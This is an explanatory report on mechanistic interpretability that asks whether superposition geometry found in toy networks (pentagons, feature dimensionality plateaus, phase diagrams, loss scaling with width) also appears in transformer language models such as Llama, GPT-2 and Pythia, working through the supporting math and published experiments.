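# Do geometric findings from small synthetic networks hold in transformer language models?

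## What is a geometric finding, and what would count as transfer?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it computes its answers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Large language models are hard to analyze this way, so many researchers begin with a toy model, a small network trained on artificial or very simple data, whose workings they can check completely. Toy models often have a tidy geometry. Only measurements on transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, can show whether the same geometry exists in them.

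In the best-known case, *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to represent many artificial properties in few dimensions, and found the properties arranged in regular shapes such as pentagons and tetrahedra. They wrote that the shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and that there was a good chance the structure was "at least partly idiosyncratic to the toy model". They expected superposition itself, the packing of more properties than there are dimensions, to generalise to real networks, but called the results on geometry and learning dynamics "much more uncertain". Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who replicated several of the experiments, reported in a comment published with the paper that the diagrams of when superposition occurs look quite different if the network uses a different simple nonlinear function. Since this result changes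 between toy networks, it may well change again in a language model.

### Activations, directions and angles

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, the layer's activations. A list of $m$ numbers is a vector: a point in a space of $m$ dimensions, or an arrow from the origin to that point. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French". Much interpretability work assumes that each feature has a direction. When the feature is present, the network adds a particular vector, the feature direction, to its activations, scaled by how strongly the feature is present. With $n$ features of strengths $f_i$ and directions $w_i$, the activation vector is

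$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n.$$

This is a hypothesis about trained networks, and it may not cover everything in them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites language-model concepts that fill several dimensions and quantities that vary along a curve.

The usual measure of the angle between two directions is cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) divided by both lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the simplest case, a later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of $h$ and $w_i$. If all directions have length 1, the result is $f_i$ plus an error from every other active feature, called interference, which equals that feature's strength times its cosine with $w_i$. For example, if "French"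 and "legal text" have a cosine of 0.2, an English contract with "legal text" at strength 1 gives a reading of 0.2 for "French". Perpendicular directions cause no interference, but a space of $m$ dimensions holds only $m$ of them. The number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $m$, so Elhage and colleagues thought that networks might represent many more than $m$ features, with a little interference between them.

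Whether a cosine is large enough to be meaningful depends on the dimension of the space. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (Jeong, Paeng and Suh, 2026) gives $\sqrt{2/(\pi m)}$ as the typical absolute cosine between random directions in $m$ dimensions. This is about 0.36 for a toy network with five dimensions and about 0.012 for Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore unremarkable in the toy network but far larger than chance would produce in Llama.

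### Neurons and the multilayer perceptron

The simplest network is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function, called the activation function, to every number in the result. The most common activation function in toy models is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each resulting number is the activation of one neuron.

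ReLU has a consequence for geometry. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain it with a network of two weight matrices and no activation function, $f(x) = xW_1W_2$. One can rotate the vector between the two matrices by any rotation $O$ and undo the rotation in the next step:

$$xW_1W_2 = (xW_1O)(O^{-1}W_2).$$

The output is the same, so the coordinate axes of the middle layer are not special. Adding a ReLU to that layer removes this freedom to rotate, because clipping negative coordinates before a rotation gives a different result from clipping them afterwards. The neuron axes are then a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture treats them differently from other directions. This favors features that line up with single neurons, though features often don't.

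Angles between feature directions do not depend on the choice of axes. Shi and colleagues describe two features that lie exactly along two neuron axes. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost. A neuron that responds to two unrelated things is therefore weak evidence that two feature directions overlap.

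### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In a transformer, a table called the embedding first turns each token into a vector. That vector starts the residual stream, a running vector at each position in the text. A layer of the transformer consists of an attention block and an MLP block, and each of them reads from the stream and adds its output back in:

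$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Attention}(x \text{ and the earlier positions}), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{MLP}(x).$$

The attention block moves information between positions using several heads that work in parallel. Each head compares a "query" vector computed at the current position with a "key" vector at that position and every earlier one, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average a third set of vectors, the "values". An output matrix then writes the average into the stream. The MLP block handles each position separately. One matrix reads from the stream, an activation function acts on the neurons, and another matrix writes back. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

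Modern transformers also rescale the stream before passing it to each block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Either way, the block's input contains very little information about the vector's original length.

Blocks only add to the stream, so multiplying the matrix with which one block writes by the matrix with which a later block reads gives the direct effect of the first on the second. Elhage and colleagues named these products virtual weights in the 2021 framework paper. They also pointed out that a typical MLP block has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that could have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.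 Real transformers are therefore plausibly under the same pressure as the toy models to fit many features into fewer dimensions.

The details vary between models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a residual stream of 2,880 dimensions with RMSNorm before every block. Instead of a single MLP, each layer has a "mixture of experts", with 32 experts in the smaller model and 128 in the larger, and a router that scores them for each token. The activation function is SwiGLU, which applies a nonlinear function to one weighted sum and multiplies the result by another, whereas ReLU acts on a single weighted sum.

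### Three kinds of geometry

In this report, "geometric finding" refers to three kinds of claim. The first concerns the angles between feature directions, such as the pentagons in the 2022 toy model. The second concerns the shape formed by a model's activations for related inputs. For example, a language model's activations for the seven days of the week may lie on a circle when projected onto a suitable plane. Shi and colleagues report evidence of this for days, months and years.

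The remaining kind of finding concerns the weight matrices. Every matrix has one input direction that it stretches most, and one output direction to which it sends that input. These are its leading right and left singular vectors. Jeong and colleagues took these vectors in each layer, computed the absolute cosine between neighbouring layers, and averaged over depth. They call a high average "geometric continuity". This measurement requires no list of features or input text, so the same formula applies to a toy network and to Llama. Angles between feature directions are much harder to compare, because researchers first have to find the features.

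### What a toy model offers and what it leaves out

Finding the features is the problem that a toy model removes. In the 2022 toy, the researchers wrote the features themselves. Each input is a list of numbers $x_i$; each number is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. The network compresses the list to a shorter vector, $h = Wx$, and tries to restore it, $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$, where $b$ is a learned offset. Training minimises the squared error, with a weight $I_i$ for how important each feature is:

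$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2.$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions. One can inspect them directly and measure the angles between them, and each column corresponds to a known feature.

The other attraction is that researchers can change every part and train again. Jeong and colleagues ran 21 configurations of a 16-layer MLP on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, removing or replacing the activation function, the normalisation and the connections that carry each layer's input forward. Most of their results are averages over three random starting points, and each configuration trained in under ten minutes on one graphics processor. Nobody can do this with a large language model. The price is a long list of differences, here between the 2022 toy and an ordinary language model:

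| | 2022 toy model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Features that occur independently and rarely | Text, where features occur together |
| Training goal | Restore the input | Predict the next token |
| Depth | One hidden layer | Many layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Components | Weighted sums and ReLU | Also attention and normalisation |
| Features | Known, because researchers chose them | Unknown, so researchers must estimate them |

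Any of these could change a geometry, including the training goal, which is easy to underrate. The toy model's loss directly penalizes every feature that the model fails to reconstruct, in proportion to an importance that the experimenter set. A language model's loss increases only when the lost feature would have improved a prediction, and nobody knows how important each feature is.

The difference in the last row also creates a measurement problem. In a language model, a shape made of feature directions depends partly on the method used to estimate them. The most common method is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard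 evaluations. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee that the language model itself uses the directions an autoencoder finds.

Toy models also differ from one another. The 2026 blog post *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* treats a model as a network plus its data, either of which can be simple or complex. The 2022 toy model is simple in both. The transformers in the 2021 framework paper had at most two layers and no MLP blocks, but they modelled real text. They also had normalisation, which the researchers left out of their analysis because one can merge it into the neighbouring weights up to a variable scaling. A small transformer of this sort can serve as an intermediate model because it shares some parts with a language model and takes little compute to retrain with parts removed.

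### Three strengths of transfer

"The finding transfers" can mean several things, and papers do not always say which. The following grades are this reference's own working distinction, not established terms:

- Same pattern: the shape or alignment seen in the toy is also visible in the transformer.
- Same law: a quantitative relation from the toy, such as how a measure changes with width, also holds in the transformer.
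- Same cause: changing the factor that produces the geometry in the toy changes the geometry of the transformer in the same way.

A shared pattern is the easiest evidence of transfer to find and to overrate. It needs to be compared with what chance alone would produce, and even a genuine pattern can have more than one possible cause. For example, Shi and colleagues say the circle of weekdays may be a single two-dimensional feature, or may arise when a layer compresses several correlated one-dimensional features.

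A law shared by toy and language models is less likely to be a coincidence, but the evidence for it covers only what was measured. The survey reviews an analysis of toy models which predicts that loss is inversely proportional to width when packing is strong. Measurements on open language models fit this prediction, but they treat each token as a feature and cover only the output end of the model, so they do not test the intermediate layers.

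Evidence for a shared cause depends on what researchers intervene on. When they replaced the part of a language model's activations that held the circle of days or months, the model's answers on two simple tasks changed. This is good evidence that the model uses the circle, but it doesn't explain why training produced one. Testing the cause requires changing the factor that the toy experiments single out, which usually means training again. Jeong and colleagues did this with the activation function, one of two conditions for continuity in their toy MLP. When they removed it from small transformers trained on Wikipedia text, continuity in one matrix of the MLP block fell from 0.66 to 0.37, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, changed by only about 3%. This counts as transfer of a cause to an intermediate model. They measured Llama-3.1-8B's weights as released, so the evidence there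 is for a shared pattern rather than a shared cause.

These grades concern the relation between two networks. The six-level scale in the survey by Shi and colleagues instead grades claims about a feature inside one network, from "some decoder can detect it" up to "the account predicts the results of new interventions". *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) is closer in purpose. It lists five respects in which a mechanism might match across language models: its function, when it develops in training, its position, its relations to other components, and its configuration in the space of weights or activations. Trott tested timing and position for attention heads that look back at the previous token, in nine training runs at each of four model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The heads appeared after roughly a thousand training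 steps in almost every run, but their position varied much more. If models that differ only in size and random starting point match in one respect and differ in another, it is too much to expect a toy network and a language model to match in all five.

A finding can also reappear in changed form. In the toy MLP of Jeong and colleagues, neighbouring layers align in both their leading input directions and their leading output directions. In transformers, the two kinds of alignment mostly appear in different matrices. Most of the matrices that read from the residual stream align in their input directions, the matrices that write to it align in their output directions, and the matrix that computes attention values shows little alignment of either kind. The pattern is not the same, but it would be wrong to call this a failure to transfer. The change is informative because it follows a difference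 between the two architectures, namely which side of each matrix connects to the stream. Without an explanation of that kind, almost any mismatch could be excused as a change of form.

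## How do small networks pack more features than they have dimensions?

The 2022 toy model of Elhage and colleagues squeezes $n$ features through $m$ hidden dimensions. Written out for a single feature, its output is

$$x_i' = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j + b_i\Big).$$

The first term is the feature's own value, scaled by the squared length of its direction. The sum is interference from the other features, and the learned offset $b_i$ shifts the total before the ReLU sets it to zero if it is negative. The directions affect the output only through their lengths and the angles between them, so rotating them all together doesn't change the output.

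Without the ReLU there is no superposition. Elhage and colleagues adapted a known result on linear networks, in which the importance-weighted loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|w_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(w_j \cdot w_i)^2.$$

The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features at full length, but the right-hand sum rises whenever two directions overlap, whether the overlap is positive or negative. So a linear network never gains by representing more than $m$ features, however sparse the inputs are. It keeps the $m$ most important ones, much as principal component analysis would.

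The ReLU changes the cost of overlap. When features are sparse, most inputs that aren't empty contain just one active feature. If that is feature $i$, at strength 1, the weighted error is

$$I_i\,\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|w_i\|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot w_i + b_j)^2.$$

A negative overlap now causes no error when feature $j$ is inactive, because the ReLU turns the negative reading into zero, which is the correct value. A negative $b_j$ can cancel a small positive overlap, but it also lowers the reading of feature $j$ when that feature is active.

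One example is a network with two hidden dimensions and five features of decreasing importance. On dense inputs, the network gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it represents four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

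### Two features on one axis

The smallest case has two features and one dimension, with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$. The hidden value is $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the two readings are $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If the input is $(0.7, 0)$, then $h = 0.7$ and the readings are 0.7 and 0, which match the input. The input $(0, 0.4)$ is also recovered exactly. But $(0.7, 0.4)$ gives $h = 0.3$ and readings of 0.3 and 0, so the first reading is too low and the second feature is lost. Two features of equal strength cancel to give $h = 0$, the same hidden value as an empty input, so no decoder could distinguish the two cases.

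How much this matters depends on how often both features are active. Shi and colleagues calculate the expected error for features that are either 0 or 1 and are active independently with probability $p$ ($1 - S$ in the earlier notation). Both are active with probability $p^2$, and the network then misses both, so the expected total error is $2p^2$. Storing only one feature and always outputting zero for the other gives an expected error of $p$. At $p = 0.05$ the errors are 0.005 and 0.05, so sharing the axis gives a tenth of the error, and it remains better up to $p = 1/2$.

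A linear readout does much worse on the same hidden value. The best linear prediction of $x_1$ is $h/2 + p$, and since half of the variance of $h$ comes from $x_2$, this prediction explains exactly half of the variance of $x_1$, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, the explained share is $1 - p/(1-p)$, which is about 95% at $p = 0.05$ and approaches 100% as $p$ shrinks. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that a poor score from a linear probe, a linear readout trained to detect a named property, doesn't show that a feature is missing.

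### Share, dedicate or drop

Adding importance to this example produces a simple phase diagram, a map of which solution is best under which conditions. Let feature 1 have importance 1 and feature 2 importance $I$, and suppose the network outputs zero for any feature it drops. Sharing the axis then has an expected loss of $(1 + I)p^2$. Dropping feature 2 costs $Ip$, and dropping feature 1 costs $p$. Sharing is cheapest when

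$$p < \frac{\min(I, 1)}{1 + I}.$$

For two equally important features, the limit is $p = 1/2$. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, the limit falls to 1/11, or about 9%. Above the limit, the more important feature should have the dimension to itself.

Elhage and colleagues mapped the same trade-off for their continuous features. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the probability that a feature is active from 1 down to 0.01. At every point they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The results fell into the same three regions: the second feature was absent, shared the axis with the first, or occupied it alone. They also compared the theoretical losses of these three solutions. The best solution changes abruptly where two loss curves cross, so they describe the boundary as a phase change. They found similar boundaries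 for three features in two dimensions.

In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the expected loss exactly for two features in one dimension, leaving out the offsets. He found that along part of the boundary, the best weights change continuously from one solution towards another rather than jumping. He also found a solution that the original analysis had missed. When both features are common and important, the best weights can be $w_1 \approx w_2 \approx 1/\sqrt{2}$, so the network stores a blend of the two and cannot distinguish them.

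### Five features in a plane

A pentagon places five directions of length 1 at intervals of 72 degrees. Each direction has a cosine of 0.309 with its two neighbours and −0.809 with the two features further away. The squared overlaps of one feature are therefore

$$2(0.309^2) + 2(0.809^2) = 0.191 + 1.309 = 1.5,$$

and the total over all five is 7.5. Shi and colleagues give the general lower bound for $n$ unit directions in $m$ dimensions as $n(n-m)/m$. Here that is $5 \times 3/2 = 7.5$, so no arrangement of five unit directions in a plane has less total squared overlap.

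Most of this interference is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. When one feature is active at strength 1, the readings for the five features, going round the pentagon, are 1, 0.309, 0, 0 and 0.309. A negative offset can also remove the false readings on the two neighbours, but it makes weaker features read too low. If every direction has a squared length of 1.45 and every offset is −0.45, the network reconstructs a single feature at strength 1 perfectly. But a feature at strength 0.5 reads as 0.28, and any feature weaker than 0.31 reads as 0. Training produces a compromise, with slightly negative offsets and slightly longer directions.

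When two features are active at once, the error can be worse than in the one-dimensional case. Suppose features 1 and 3 are both at strength 1, with feature 2 lying between them. Without offsets, the outputs for features 1 and 3 are each $1 - 0.809 = 0.191$, while the inactive feature 2 has the largest output, $0.309 + 0.309 = 0.618$. The pentagon is a good solution only because features are rarely active together. If each feature is active 5% of the time, about 20% of inputs contain exactly one active feature and only about 2% contain more.

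### Feature dimensionality and its plateaus

To measure how much of the hidden space each feature occupies, Elhage and colleagues defined a feature dimensionality, equal to

$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\|w_i\|^4 + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

If all directions have length 1, $D_i$ is 1 divided by the sum of 1 and the feature's squared overlaps with the others. A feature perpendicular to all others has $D_i = 1$. For a feature in a pentagon, the squared overlaps add up to 1.5, so $D_i = 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5$.

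$D_i$ has a simple formula for regular shapes. The $k$ unit directions of such a shape fill $r$ dimensions evenly, meaning that the sum of their squared projections is the same for every axis. Each direction has length 1, so the squared projections of all $k$ directions onto $r$ perpendicular axes add up to $k$. The sum for any one axis is therefore $k/r$. This is the denominator of $D_i$, so $D_i = r/k$.

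| Arrangement | Features $k$ | Dimensions $r$ | Cosines with the other features | $D = r/k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2, twice | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3, three times | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.309 twice, −0.809 twice | 2/5 |

Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, at many levels of sparsity. As features became rarer, the average number of dimensions per represented feature fell, but it levelled off at 1 and again at 1/2. The dimensionalities of individual features clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8. The last is the value for eight features arranged as a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted).

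These values appear because the network divides its 30 dimensions into small perpendicular subspaces and places one small shape in each, rather than spreading the 400 features evenly. Features in different subspaces don't interfere, which limits how many errors can add up on one input. Each shape has a small whole number of features and dimensions, so $r/k$ can take only a few values. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle in a plane plus an opposite pair on the remaining axis. The triangle's features then have a dimensionality of 2/3 and the pair's have 1/2, whereas an even split would give all five 3/5. As sparsity changes, features move from one kind of shape to another.

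The plateau at 1/2 is long because at most $2m$ directions in $m$ dimensions can all be at least 90 degrees apart, and opposite pairs reach that limit. They are the densest packing in which a single active feature causes no false readings. Adding even one more feature creates positive overlaps, so features must become considerably rarer before adding more is worthwhile.

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a more general account. They study the matrix $WW^{T}$, which acts on the hidden space and, unlike a table of pairwise overlaps, does not depend on the order of the features. In their example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" form an opposite pair on a separate axis. $WW^{T}$ scales every vector in the plane by 3/2 and every vector on the axis by 2, and the features' dimensionalities are the reciprocals,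 2/3 and 1/2. For the toy model, they prove that when the features use all the available capacity, each feature lies inside a single subspace that $WW^{T}$ scales uniformly, and the features in each subspace fill it evenly.

Filling a subspace evenly does not by itself limit the features' dimensionalities to a short list of fractions, however. If the features in a subspace have different lengths, the longer ones have a higher dimensionality, and almost any set of values is possible. The plateaus also require small groups of features and equal lengths, both of which depend on the loss and the data.

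### How stable are the shapes within this model?

The shapes deform when features differ, and a large enough difference produces a new shape. Elhage and colleagues started from a regular pentagon in which each feature was active 5% of the time, then varied the frequency of one feature. The other four moved away from that feature as it became more common and closer to it as it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched to two pairs of opposite features and dropped the rare one. Training often stopped in the worse of the two arrangements, so the researchers trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. The published shapes are therefore closer to the best solution than to what a single training run would produce.

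Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, analysed the extreme case in which every input contains exactly one active feature. They derived an exact formula for the loss and proved that, in two hidden dimensions, regular polygons with up to eight corners are critical points, where the gradient is zero. With six features, a pentagon that leaves one out has a loss of 0.069, while a hexagon has a loss of 0.048. During training, the loss stays nearly flat for long periods and then drops suddenly as the arrangement changes, typically to a more complex one with lower loss.

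Elhage and colleagues noted that their own networks do not arrange six independent features in a hexagon, probably because their inputs sometimes contained two or more active features, whereas those in Chen and colleagues' analysis never did. A small change in the data can thus change the best polygon even if the network stays the same.

### A different task removes the small shapes

Sachan's group at Redwood Research changed the task itself. In the model that Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied, the network does not restore its input. It has to compute a single number, $y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, using fewer squaring neurons than there are features. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

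$$(\kappa - 1)\sum_i (\|w_i\|^2 - v_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the kurtosis of a feature, the average of its fourth power. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when most of the variation comes from rare, large values. Sparsity raises kurtosis. A feature that is active with probability $p$ and, when active, is uniformly distributed around zero has $\kappa = 9/(5p)$, which is 3 at $p = 0.6$ and 36 at $p = 0.05$. As $\kappa$ grows, representing features accurately matters more relative to avoiding overlap.

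Scherlis and colleagues treat the result as a budget allocation problem. Their "capacity" of a feature is the same quantity as its feature dimensionality, and they prove that the capacities add up to at most $m$. If $\kappa$ is at most 3, each additional fraction of a dimension is at least as valuable as the one before, so the best allocation gives whole dimensions to the $m$ most important features and nothing to the rest. Above 3, returns diminish, and spreading capacity out can be better. Features then share dimensions if their importance lies between $2\lambda/(\kappa - 1)$ and $\lambda$, the importance at which a feature gets a whole dimension. With $\kappa = 36$, the lower limit is about $0.06\lambda$, so features whose importance differs by a factor of 17 can share dimensions.

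This agrees with the 2022 toy model's main finding that rarer features share dimensions more. The phase diagram kept its general shape when ReLU or GELU (a smoothed version of ReLU) replaced squaring. Common features still went abruptly from having no dimension to having a whole one, while rare features changed gradually, passing through shared dimensions.

The quadratic model's geometry was very different from the ReLU model's. All the partly represented features formed one large group that filled its subspace evenly, with no division into pairs or triangles. With seven equally important features in three dimensions and $\kappa$ above 3, each feature in the quadratic model gets a capacity of 3/7. In the ReLU model, seven features in three dimensions can form a pentagon and an opposite pair, with dimensionalities of 2/5 and 1/2 per feature. The phase diagram of the 2022 model has a wide region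 near 1/2. The quadratic model has no such region, and its capacity changes steadily with importance.

Scherlis and colleagues explain this through the lengths of the feature directions. Within one group, a feature's squared length must be proportional to its capacity. The quadratic loss leads to that proportion anyway, so using a single large group doesn't increase the loss. They suggest that the reconstruction loss favours other lengths, which the network can choose more freely if it has many small groups. Another difference is that the formula above penalises negative and positive overlaps equally, so opposite pairs lose the advantage that the ReLU gave them.

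The size of the groups matters for interpretability. If the groups are small, some rotation of the hidden space makes each axis mix only a few features. With one large group, every axis mixes many features under any rotation.

### What counts as recovering a feature

Both of these models penalise false readings, and removing that penalty changes how many features fit. Suppose the loss covers only one active target feature in each input and ignores the other outputs. A network can then represent 100 features as unit directions spaced evenly around a circle, 3.6 degrees apart. An active feature has a reading of 1 and its nearest neighbours have readings of 0.998, so the largest output is still the correct one. Trained networks do something similar, though less neatly. One such network had 100 features, two dimensions, no ReLU and weak background activity from other features. When each feature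 was presented alone, its own output was the largest for 31 of the 100. With no background activity, the number exceeds 50.

This shows that superposition doesn't always need a nonlinear function in the network. But it is weak evidence about how many usable features a layer can hold, because picking the largest output is itself a nonlinear step that happens outside the network. A later layer in a real network usually has to read a feature without being given which one is active, and a false reading of 0.998 would make the result useless. The lenient loss still has some justification, since some real training goals do focus on one correct answer. A claim that a network stores a given number of features in $m$ dimensions is hard to interpret unless it specifies how much error is acceptable and what reads the features.

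### Sharing without a shortage

Features can share neurons, as well as dimensions, when there are too few for each feature to have its own. Elhage and colleagues found this when they added a ReLU to the hidden layer. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the axes that correspond to neurons differ from other directions. In a network with ten features and five neurons, the neurons mostly represented one feature each when features were common, and several each when features were rare. The researchers trained 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity and showed the one with the lowest loss.

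A neuron can also come to represent several features when the network has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) and trace it to the random starting weights. By chance, one neuron may at first be the best match for two unrelated features. If a penalty on total activation, noise in the neurons or something else in training also pushes activity onto few neurons, the initial advantage grows until that neuron represents both.

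With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, the expected number of shared neurons is roughly $n^2/4m$. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs of features, and each pair has the same best neuron with probability $1/m$, so about $n^2/2m$ pairs collide. In half of these collisions, the two features have the same sign on that neuron, so they interfere and one has to move. In the other half, the signs are opposite and the ReLU at the output separates the features, so both can stay. For 256 features, this leaves about 64 shared neurons with 256 neurons and about 4 with 4,096. Simulations over that range followed the formula.

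In these simulations each input contained a single feature, so two features on one neuron were never active together. If they sometimes were, they would interfere with each other, and longer training might separate them. The size of the effect in realistic data is therefore uncertain. Still, neither a polysemantic neuron nor an overlapping pair of directions is enough to conclude that a network has run out of space, though this is a common inference. Two features that share a neuron in this way have opposite directions and a dimensionality of 1/2, exactly like a pair in the 2022 toy model, even though thousands of neurons may be free.

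### The robust and the fragile parts

The link between sparsity and sharing has the best support. It holds for networks that reconstruct their input and for networks that compute a sum, with several activation functions, and for neurons as well as directions. Sparsity favors sharing because most of the damage from sharing occurs when features are active together, and this becomes rare faster than the features themselves do. The exact threshold depends on the features' importance, the distribution of their values and the loss. Features can also share dimensions for reasons other than sparsity, as the accidental collisions show.

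Other researchers have reproduced the polytopes, but the shapes depend on the features, the network's width and the length of training. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reported that they had easily reproduced the results using the same setup, with similar plots of feature dimensionality and of the jumps during training. Two of the original researchers, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, added that the shapes tend to be cleaner when more features compete for space and when training lasts longer. The arrangement also changes when features are correlated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), a ReLU network arranged correlated features in a circle when the hidden layer was very narrow and in opposite pairs when it was wider.

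A language model meets few of the conditions that produce clean shapes, so not finding pentagons in one would be weak evidence against superposition. It would be better to test whether rarer features overlap more than common ones of similar importance, because the toy models all predict this despite their different geometries.

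## Do language models pack features in the same way?

A language model's embedding and unembedding (output) matrices each hold one vector for every token. With 50,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, many of these vectors have to overlap. Researchers who treat each token as a feature can measure the angles between the vectors without first training a sparse autoencoder. Tokens are only a rough stand-in for features, though, because a property such as "legal text" has no row in either matrix.

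### How width limits the loss in a toy model

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used token vectors to test a prediction from a modified version of the 2022 toy model. In their version, all features count equally in the loss but occur at different rates. Feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i \propto 1/i^{\alpha}$, so a few common features dominate more as $\alpha$ grows. On average, one feature is active per input. Most of the networks compress 1,000 features into 10 to 100 dimensions, and the larger ones compress 10,240 features into 8 to 1,024 dimensions.

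Liu and colleagues controlled the packing through weight decay, a standard training technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Strong decay removes the directions of rare features, leaving at most about $m$ features in $m$ dimensions, which they call weak superposition. Little decay, or a modified rule that pulls every feature direction towards length 1, produces strong superposition, in which the network represents nearly all the features and their directions overlap.

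Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features that the network drops. If the network keeps the $m$ most common features, the loss is roughly proportional to $\sum_{i>m} p_i$, which falls as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$ when $\alpha$ is above 1 and features far outnumber dimensions. Under strong superposition, the network keeps every feature, and the loss comes from interference, which grows with the squared overlaps between feature directions. If the directions are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the squared overlap averages about $1/m$, so doubling the width should halve the loss.

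| Regime | Main source of loss | Exponent $\alpha_m$ in loss $\propto 1/m^{\alpha_m}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weak superposition, $\alpha > 1$ | Dropped features | About $\alpha - 1$ |
| Strong superposition, $\alpha$ below about 1.5 | Overlaps between all features | About 1 |
| Strong superposition, larger $\alpha$ | Overlaps between rare features | About $2(\alpha - 1)$ |

Training confirmed this pattern. In the larger networks with strong superposition, the fitted exponent was 1.01 when feature frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 when they fell as a power law and 0.89 when they fell linearly. Making more features active per input raised the loss but left the exponent unchanged. The last row of the table has the weakest theoretical support, because it rests on a conjecture about the worst case rather than on a solution of the model.

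### The comparison with language models

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every row of every output matrix had nonzero length, so these models represent far more tokens than they have dimensions. The mean squared overlap between rows roughly followed $1/m$, although the researchers call the data "quite noisy" and did not fit a line to them. Token frequencies followed a power law with $\alpha$ close to 1, within the range where the toy model predicts a loss exponent of 1.

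To test that prediction, they measured each model's loss on four text collections and fitted

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_0.$$

The constant $L_0$ is the loss that extra width cannot remove, such as the loss from inherent uncertainty about which word comes next. It has a separate value for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection, while $C$ and $\alpha_m$ are the same for all of them. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. A published scaling law for another family, DeepMind's Chinchilla models, implies 0.88 ± 0.06.

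The small synthetic networks and the language models both follow the $1/m$ law, which is hard to reconcile with weak superposition. At $\alpha = 1$, a network that drops features has a loss proportional to $\ln(n/m)$. With 50,000 tokens, widening such a network from 768 to 8,192 dimensions would reduce its loss by a factor of only 2.3, compared with 10.7 under the $1/m$ law.

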